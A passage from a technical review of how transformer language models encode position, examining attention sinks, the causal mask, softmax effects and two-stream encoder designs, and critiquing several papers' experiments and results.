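Wu and colleagues also doubt that the mask supplies a complete position code. They trained two-layer attention networks on a task in which the answer was always near the beginning or the end of the sequence. With a causal mask and no position scheme, the networks learned to favour the first position but not the last, whereas networks with RoPE learned both. This is consistent with the mask mainly favouring early tokens, although results from such small networks may not apply to deep ones.

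### Deleting the positional component

Dong and colleagues tested whether later tokens depend on the first ones by deleting parts of the value vectors in every head after the first layer. The table gives the resulting perplexities, with "basis" short for "positional basis", their name for the positional component.

| Model | Nothing deleted | Basis of first four tokens | Basis of later tokens | Whole value of first four tokens |
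|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, rotary | 6.06 | Over 1,000 | 6.11 | 11.98 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.74 | Over 1,000 | 6.60 | 16.27 |
| Yi-9B | 7.08 | Over 1,000 | 6.52 | 8.03 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 7.97 | 217 | 7.98 | 9.51 |

The later tokens run from position 4 to position 256 in TinyLlama, and from position 32 to position 256 in the other models. Deleting their positional basis had almost no effect, and perplexity fell slightly in Llama-3 and Yi. Dong and colleagues conclude that the positional vectors of the initial tokens largely shape those of later tokens.

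The last column makes this explanation hard to accept for the rotary models. If missing positional information made the text after the first four tokens unpredictable, deleting the whole value should do at least as much damage, since that removes the positional information too. It did far less, so the damage must come mainly from what remains in the value after the positional basis is removed.

The sink is a likely explanation. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports that the sink token's value has a much smaller variance than other tokens' values, which suggests that it is a short vector. Suppose the sink receives 90 percent of a head's attention and has a value of zero, while the other tokens' values average u. The head's output then averages 0.1u. Deleting the sink's whole value would not change this output. But the zero value is the sum of the global mean, which is close to u, and a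 positional basis close to −u. Deleting only the basis leaves the sink with a value close to u, which raises the head's average output at every later token from 0.1u to about u.

Yi also fits this account, but its positional and contextual parts must largely cancel each other. Deleting the first four tokens' positional vector, mean included, raised its perplexity to 38, and deleting only the contextual part raised it to 42, but deleting both raised it only to 8. This cancellation could happen if the sink falls on different tokens among the first four in different texts, because the average at each position would then mix sinks with ordinary tokens.

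Dong and colleagues also removed the positional vector or basis from queries and keys. In the rotary TinyLlama, attention to the initial tokens dropped sharply, and attention declined less with distance. The attention sinks at the initial tokens also disappeared in the three larger models, but the paper describes long-range decay as still present in them. RoPE could produce that decay without the positional component.

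The loss of the sinks is again ambiguous. With a causal mask, the first token's hidden state depends only on that token. Ruscio and colleagues confirmed this in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, where the start token's hidden state was identical across eight prompts at every layer. Its contextual part is therefore exactly zero, and the "positional vector" at position 1 is the start token's entire hidden state. Deleting this vector from the keys removes the sink whether or not the model uses the vector as a marker of position.

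These experiments show that the first tokens' average vectors matter a great deal, but they don't show that a rotary model uses position later in the text. A better test would leave the first tokens alone and swap, for example, the positional components of positions 300 and 500. Dong and colleagues came closest to this test when they extended the context window of a model with no position scheme by replacing the positional vectors after the fourth token with stretched versions.

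### The softmax denominator

Ruscio and colleagues start from the attention weights instead of the averages. Suppose a head's score depends only on distance d, through some function f(d). At position t, softmax then gives a token d places back a weight of

exp(f(d)) / Z(t), where Z(t) = exp(f(0)) + exp(f(1)) + … + exp(f(t − 1))

The numerator depends only on distance, but the denominator gains a term with every new token, so the weight depends on absolute position. How long this lasts depends on how quickly attention falls with distance. The table shows the weight a token gives itself:

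| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal attention at all distances | 100% | 50% | 33% | 10% | 1% |
| Attention halves with each step back | 100% | 67% | 57% | 50% | 50% |

The softmax denominator keeps changing with absolute position in a head that attends broadly, but levels off after a few tokens in a head that attends to nearby ones. A changing denominator gives the hidden states a positional component when the first token is unusual, because that token's share of the attention shrinks as the denominator grows. The change isn't enough on its own, because the weights still ignore content and sum to 1.

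Ruscio and colleagues define leakage as the variance in a head's scores that the two tokens' absolute positions explain beyond a fit based on distance alone. That fit already has a separate value for every distance, so the two positions add only one free parameter, a linear trend with position among pairs that are equally far apart. The measure would therefore miss a position effect that rises and falls over the text.

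They then changed the attention computation without retraining the models:

| Model | Normal leakage | Mask removed | Rotation disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0143 | 0.0051 | 0.0413 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.0153 | 0.0014 | 0.0496 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0182 | 0.0022 | 0.0391 |

Removing the mask eliminated 65 to 91 percent of the leakage. Disabling the rotation increased the leakage two- to threefold, and assigning the rotation speeds to the wrong entries had a similar effect. Rotation is therefore not the source of the leakage, and may partly hide position-dependent content in the queries and keys. However, without rotation the scores should also vary less with distance, which would increase the share explained by anything else.

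The mask experiment is evidence that most of the absolute position in a rotary model's hidden states comes from the mask. Ruscio and colleagues attribute the leakage that disappears with the mask to the softmax denominator and the rest to the hidden states, but their measure doesn't support such a clean division. They compute leakage from scores, which a layer calculates before softmax divides by the denominator. The denominator can therefore affect leakage only through the hidden states it helps produce for later layers.

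The exact percentages are also uncertain. In the layer-by-layer results for Mistral, the share that remains without the mask is about half in the first layer and almost 90 percent by layer 25, which is incompatible with an overall figure of 12 percent. Removing the mask also gives the model access to later tokens, which it never had in training, so some of the change may reflect a general breakdown, as the paper acknowledges.

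In Llama-3.2-3B with the mask removed, Ruscio and colleagues replaced the start token's embedding with that of a random token. Leakage for the first five queries fell 40 percent, from 0.115 to 0.068. This supports a limited role for the start token's identity, since the drop equals only about 16 percent of the leakage for the same queries with the mask in place. The experiment also doesn't directly test what happens when the first token attends only to itself, because without the mask it could attend to the whole text.

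Ruscio and colleagues found the direction in Llama-3.2-1B's hidden states that best predicted position and projected it out, which reduced leakage by only 3 percent. Disabling the 52 heads that attended most to the sink reduced it by 8 percent, and disabling 52 random heads by 17 percent. They conclude that the positional information is spread over many directions and heads. However, removing one direction can't rule out a low-dimensional positional component, since Song and Zhong detected around ten directions in Llama 2.

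### A single entry that tracks position

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, provide the most direct evidence that the mask creates a positional signal far from the start. They averaged hidden states over 2,000 random strings of 1,000 tokens, discarded the first 30 positions, and looked for entries that rose or fell steadily with position. Every model they examined had such entries, including entry 213 in Mistral-7B and entry 2,393 in Llama 2 7B. The average of each entry at a given position is that entry of the global mean plus the positional component. The Llama 2 entry is not one of the two with massive activations, so the first full stop is less likely to explain it.

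Yu and colleagues then tested what determines the value of entry 213. When they cropped the causal mask so that tokens 400 to 600 could no longer attend to the first 400, the entry changed sharply at those tokens. It barely changed when they kept the original mask and subtracted 200 from the same tokens' position indices, which set their rotation angles. The entry therefore seems to depend on how much earlier text a token can attend to, and hardly at all on the token's position index.

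Yu and colleagues also tested whether the model uses such signals. In a retrieval task, Mistral had to find the value for a given key in a list of 50 key–value pairs, and it did worst when the pair was in the middle. They cropped the mask in early layers so that the tokens in the correct pair could attend only to each other and the first token of the text. Attention to that pair then rose in layers 15 to 20, and Mistral retrieved values from the middle of the list almost as well as from the beginning. The mask was unchanged in those later layers, so the effect must have travelled through the hidden states. However, cropping also stops the preceding pairs from influencing the content of those tokens, so position may not be the only cause.

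A more specific intervention left the sink untouched. Subtracting 0.3 from entry 213 at the tokens of one pair, in layers 15 to 20, raised the attention to that pair above the level of the first pair in the list, whether or not that pair was the correct one. Because the sink was unaffected, this is much better evidence than Dong and colleagues' deletions that a rotary model uses a positional signal. A control that subtracted the same amount from an unrelated entry would make the evidence stronger still.

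In Vicuna-7B, a model derived from Llama, multiplying entry 2,393 by more than 1 shifted attention towards the beginning of the list, while a negative multiplier shifted it towards the end. Changing the corresponding entry had mixed effects on performance in other models. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, average accuracy at answering questions from 20 documents rose from 31.3 to 40.6 percent, but in the 13-billion-parameter version, accuracy on the key–value task fell from 71.0 to 53.9 percent.

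### Position or token identity as the anchor

Ruscio and colleagues argue that the sink belongs to the start token, not the first position. When they moved the start token to the ninth position in Llama-3.2-1B, the strongest head gave it 92 percent of its attention. When they put a random uncommon word at the first position instead, that word received less than 5 percent. But their results also show a positional effect, because the first position still received 59 percent after the start token moved.

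Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, measured both effects by swapping the start token with the sixteenth token. The table shows the share of heads that gave a position more than 30 percent of their attention on average:

| Model | Position 1, before the swap | Position 1, after the swap | Position 16, after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93% | 92% | 76% |
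| Llama-3.2-3B | 99% | 89% | 43% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 17% | 64% |

Both accounts are partly right, and how much each explains depends on the model. In the Llama models, any token at the first position becomes a sink, and the start token also becomes one at other positions. In Mistral, sinks depend mostly on the start token. Peng and colleagues found the same difference when they removed the start token. From the third layer on, the share of heads with a sink at the first position stayed at 91 percent in Llama-3.2-1B but fell from 88 to 2 percent in Mistral. They suggest that Mistral's sliding-window attention kept later tokens from attending to the start token for much of training, so the model never learned to build a sink from position.

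Peng and colleagues' result for Llama-3.2-1B conflicts with Ruscio and colleagues' figure of less than 5 percent for the same model. The choice of layer may explain the conflict, because removing the start token did weaken the sink in the first two layers, and Ruscio and colleagues don't state which layer their figure is for. Kiya and colleagues' results for other Llama models agree with Peng and colleagues', so the evidence favours the view that Llama can rebuild the sink from position alone.

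Kiya and colleagues also tested what makes the first position special. Changing the rotary index of the first token's key had little effect on the sink. Forcing the sixteenth token to attend only to itself turned it into a sink for 84 percent of heads in Llama 2 7B and 74 percent in Llama-3.2-3B, compared with under 1 percent before. It did so for 51 percent of heads in Qwen2-7B but 15 percent in Mistral.

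When Llama-3.2-3B was given sequences of one repeated token, massive activations appeared at every position. Every token could attend to all earlier ones, but averaging identical values gives the same value back. When a different token came second or third, massive activations appeared only at the positions before it. Llama therefore detects an attention output that contains a single unmixed value. In ordinary text, this happens automatically only at the first position, because the mask leaves the first token with nothing else to average. Sink formation depends on position only through this effect of the mask.

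Training can also change which token becomes the anchor. In *Attention Needs to Focus*, the researchers inserted the same special token at a fixed position throughout pretraining. This token replaced the first token as the attention sink when it was at position 2, but the first token remained the sink when the special token was at about position 16 or later.

This dispute matters to the averaging method mainly at the start of the text. If every sequence begins with the same start token, averaging over texts cannot separate the effect of that token from that of being first. Repeating the measurements without a start token would show how much of the positional component remains, and the results so far suggest more would remain in Llama than in Mistral.

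### How far into the text the signal reaches

Ruscio and colleagues found that leakage was small after about 25 tokens, while Yu and colleagues discarded the first 30 tokens and still found a steady trend over the next 970. In Llama-3.2-3B, average leakage was 0.30 for the first five queries, 0.016 for positions 25 to 49 and 0.003 beyond position 200, where absolute position explained an extra 0.3 percent of the variance in scores. A signal this weak can still show up clearly in an average over 2,000 strings, where most of the effect of content cancels, so the two findings conflict less than they appear to.

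The leakage measure may also exaggerate the decline. Much of the early leakage could come from the sink, since the first token gets higher scores than other tokens at the same distance. The first token is one of three visible keys at position 3 but one of 200 at position 200, so it contributes less to the measure at later positions even if every head still attends to it strongly. The size of this effect depends on how the researchers sampled the pairs.

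A weak signal can still affect behaviour when a model must choose among many similar candidates, as in the key–value task. All 50 pairs have the same format, so a small, consistent difference in score can change which ones receive the most attention. In ordinary text, differences in content would usually outweigh the signal.

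## Models built to keep position and content apart

Song and Zhong's method separates position from content in a trained model whose layers could mix them. Designers can also build the separation into the model by reserving some entries of the hidden state for position and the rest for content. The two approaches define position differently, because Song and Zhong's average over texts captures whatever depends on position alone, wherever that lies in the vector, while the reserved entries hold whatever the model learns to store there, which may include more than position.

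### Earlier designs

Kitaev and Klein (2018), in *Constituency Parsing with a Self-Attentive Encoder*, built a transformer that divides sentences into grammatical phrases. They gave position half of each vector and split every weight matrix into two blocks, one for each half. The table shows accuracy on newspaper sentences as F1, which combines the share of proposed phrases that are right with the share of real phrases found:

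| Embeddings | Weight matrices | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Added together | Whole | 92.67 |
| Side by side | Whole | 92.60 |
| Added together | Split | 92.63 |
| Side by side | Split | 93.15 |

Reserving entries for position doesn't help by itself, because the next weight matrix can mix the position and content halves again. Splitting the matrices cuts the number of weights in half, but the third row shows that having fewer weights doesn't by itself explain the gain.

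Two later encoders separate position from content in the attention scores but not in the hidden state, which can still pick up position from attention outputs. *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training* (Ke, He and Liu, 2020) dropped the two mixed terms, which pair position with content, because they looked nearly uniform in BERT. It computed the position–position term once for all layers. *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used relative distances, kept the mixed terms and dropped the position–position term, on the grounds that the link between "deep" and "learning" is much stronger when the words are adjacent. Both models beat comparable BERT-style models on standard language tasks, so it's unclear how much the mixed terms matter.

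### An encoder with two streams

Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski extended the separation to the hidden state in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*. Their model is a six-layer version of NeoBERT with 768 entries per token, of which 48 form a positional stream and 720 a semantic stream. They chose such a small positional stream because of Song and Zhong's low-rank results. A learned position embedding starts the positional stream, and the token embedding starts the semantic one. The attention score in each head is

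score(i, j) = semantic product + positional product + b(i − j)

where b is a learned bias that depends on distance. The bias is precise for nearby tokens, becomes coarser further away, and is the same for all distances beyond 128. The score has no mixed terms.

The two streams interact in the attention and feed-forward steps. In attention, softmax turns the combined score into a single set of weights, which the model uses to average the values of both streams. The feed-forward step then takes both streams as input and computes a separate update for each, so a line break in the semantic stream can change the positional stream.

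The model learned to fill in masked words in web text, and it predicts them from the semantic stream alone. The paper reports about 22 billion training tokens, but 70,000 batches of 256 texts with at most 512 tokens each contain at most 9.2 billion. Lequeu and colleagues trained three ordinary versions of NeoBERT in the same way, one each with learned absolute embeddings, a learned relative bias and rotary embeddings. None of these baselines combines absolute embeddings with a relative bias, as the two-stream model does, so any difference in results could come from this combination rather than from separating position and content.

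### The learned position embeddings

In the two-stream model, the first two principal components account for 94.1 percent of the variance of the learned position embeddings, compared with about 76 percent for a random walk. The limit of 48 entries doesn't explain this concentration, since the model uses so few of them. Both components are slow waves, with 98.4 and 99.0 percent of their power in the lowest four frequencies of the cosine transform.

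In the absolute-position baseline, the first two components hold only 23.4 percent, and less than 0.2 percent of their power is in the lowest four frequencies. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that all trained transformers represent position as a smooth, low-rank curve.

Wang and Chen (2020), in *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, compared the position embeddings of three pretrained models and found that BERT's needed many more components than GPT-2's to capture most of their variance. They also trained a linear regression to predict each position from its embedding, with an average error of 34 positions for BERT, 6 for RoBERTa and 1 for GPT-2. The regression had 768 inputs but only about 410 training positions, so it could fit those positions almost regardless of their order. Its error on the remaining positions mostly shows whether each vector fits smoothly between its neighbours.

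Wang and Chen suggest that the training task causes the difference. BERT and RoBERTa fill gaps using the words on both sides, so nearby words may be enough, making a precise position in the whole text less necessary. GPT-2 predicts each word using only the words before it. BERT's table also has a visible break at position 128, because the first stage of its training used sequences of that length.

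Lequeu and colleagues compared the embedding tables, so the positional averages in the baseline's later layers could still be low-rank even though its table is high-dimensional. If two components hold 23.4 percent of the table's variance, the larger one holds between 11.7 and 23.4 percent, which gives a stable rank between 4.3 and 8.5. BERT's positional component starts with a similar stable rank of 9.2, which falls to about 2 with depth.

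The frequency result is also compatible with some smoothness. The lowest four frequencies only include waves of up to one and a half cycles over the text. A wave with ten cycles over 512 positions would fall outside them, even though its phase changes by only about 7 degrees from one position to the next.

The relative bias may explain much of the contrast between the two tables. It already distinguishes a token one place away from a token two places away, so the absolute embeddings only have to supply a rough location. The baseline has no such bias, so its embeddings must supply both the rough location and the finer distinctions, which requires faster waves. Lequeu and colleagues also link the simplicity of the positional stream to the relative bias. Adding the same bias to the absolute-position baseline would test this explanation. If the baseline's table also became two-dimensional, the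 separation of the streams would not be the cause.

### From position to document structure

Two components account for about 90 percent of the positional stream's variance throughout the layers, but the stream comes to represent more than position. When Lequeu and colleagues plotted its hidden states for a long document, tokens from the same sentence formed clusters, which became more distinct in deeper layers. The positional part of the attention scores also formed blocks that matched sentences and paragraphs.

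Shared attention weights could create such clusters by themselves. Suppose positions 1 to 4 form one sentence, positions 5 to 8 form another, and each token attends equally to every token in its own sentence. If the positional value is the position number, the average is 2.5 for each token in the first sentence and 6.5 for each token in the second. However, the researchers also trained a version in which the feed-forward step was split between the streams, and concluded that sharing this step is what lets the model encode structure.

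Averaging over texts would remove much of this structure, because sentences start at different positions in different texts. Song and Zhong's decomposition would therefore place it in the contextual component, even though it lies in the positional stream.

Linear probes show where the model stores different kinds of position. The table gives R² after layer 4, the second-to-last layer, for a token's position in the text, the number of its segment (roughly, its sentence) and its progress through that segment:

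| Hidden state | Position in text | Segment number | Progress through segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary baseline | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Relative-bias baseline | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Absolute-position baseline | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Two-stream model, both streams | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Positional stream only | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Semantic stream only | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

The positional stream contains almost no information about progress through a segment, and a probe can read that progress entirely from the semantic stream. The architecture has therefore separated rough location from content but left this other positional information mixed in with the content.

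The segment probe is weaker evidence of structure than the plots. Segment numbers rise almost in step with position, so a model given only the position would also score well. In every row, the first two scores differ by at most 0.05. A better test would check whether the positional stream predicts the segment number more accurately than the token's exact position does.

Other models that let content change position also develop structured positions. In *Rethinking Addressing in Language Models via Contexualized Equivariant Positional Encoding*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) keep separate position vectors and update them with content at every layer. In *REPO*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) add a small network that computes a position number for each token from its hidden state, which replaces the usual index in RoPE. They continued training the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2,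 an open rotary model. In their examples, the computed positions reflected divisions in the text, such as the boundaries between worked examples in a prompt. This suggests that the link between position and structure is not limited to small encoders. However, their model's hidden state still mixes position with content.

### Position in the last layer

In the absolute-position baseline, the probe's R² for position in the text drops from 0.82 after layer 4 to 0.24 after layer 5, the last layer. Lequeu and colleagues attribute this to the prediction task, which uses the whole final hidden state and so favors replacing positional information with information about the missing word. The two-stream model predicts from the semantic stream alone, so it can leave the positional stream intact.

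The comparison is less favourable to the two-stream model than it sounds. Its positional stream receives no training signal in the last layer, so the main probe results for that stream stop at layer 4, where the two-stream model scores 0.92 and the baseline scores 0.82, a much smaller gap. In the last layer, the semantic stream, which the model uses for prediction, scores 0.18, slightly below the baseline's 0.24. It therefore seems to contain no more positional information than the baseline's vector.

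Lequeu and colleagues found better evidence about the cause by training another two-stream model, which predicted words from both streams. It lost a large amount of positional information in the last layer. The architecture was otherwise the same, so the prediction task must have caused the loss. This supports the same explanation for the late decline in GPT-2, although GPT-2 predicts the next word instead of a missing one.

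### Effects on performance

The separation barely lowers scores on standard benchmarks. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the two-stream model averages 0.78, compared with 0.79 for both the absolute-position and rotary baselines. On MTEB, which tests text embeddings, it scores 0.46, compared with 0.47 for the best baseline. On SQuAD, a question-answering test, its F1 score is 0.86, the same as the rotary baseline's.

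The gains are larger on Flash-Holmes, which uses probes to test hidden states for 65 linguistic phenomena. The two-stream model beats all three baselines on 42 of them and ties the best baseline on 7 more. It scores 0.89 on sentence order, compared with 0.72 for the best baseline. But it does much worse on a few phenomena, such as the gender of a sentence's subject, where it scores 0.57 and the rotary baseline scores 0.75.

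Part of the two-stream model's advantage may come from size, because the baselines have only 720 entries per hidden state. The paper's appendix includes a rotary model with 768. Adding this model to the comparison reduces the two-stream model's outright wins from 42 to 30. The two-stream model does better than the larger rotary model on 35 of the 65 phenomena.

The results also seem to contain an error. The absolute-position and relative-bias baselines have identical scores on all 65 phenomena, to two decimal places. These models differ clearly on GLUE (0.79 and 0.75), so the table probably lists one model's results twice. If it omits the absolute-position baseline's results, the most relevant comparison is missing.

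### Applying the results to ordinary language models

The two-stream model also numbers positions differently from ordinary models. During training, Lequeu and colleagues shifted each text's position numbers by a random amount, so a text of 100 tokens could start anywhere from position 0 to position 412. This makes typical openings less likely to influence the position embeddings. Unlike in GPT-2, a token's position number doesn't reliably show how far it is from the start of the text.

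The separation may be harder to achieve in a decoder, because the causal mask could supply position to the semantic stream even without a positional embedding. Partly for this reason, Lequeu and colleagues chose an encoder, which has no causal mask, for their two-stream model. They leave decoders and larger models to future work.

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention is a partial test of this separation in decoders. It compresses each hidden state into a short vector, which supplies the values and the unrotated part of the keys. The rotary part of the keys comes directly from the full hidden state. The compressed vector therefore doesn't have to carry position, though it can still receive positional information from the hidden state.

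S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, trained a 24-layer model of this type with 114 million parameters. They used a probe to assign each token to one of 16 position ranges. At layer 12, the probe was right 21.7 percent of the time with the compressed vector and 37.2 percent with the full hidden state, where chance is 6.25 percent. The compressed vector therefore keeps about half of the full hidden state's advantage over chance, although *Through the Bottleneck* describes it as holding pure content, with accuracy near chance.

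The other half may have disappeared simply because the vector has 128 entries instead of 512. The accuracy of a probe for token identity also fell, from 96.5 to 73.4 percent. Compressing the same hidden states with a random matrix would show how much positional information disappears without any training to remove it.
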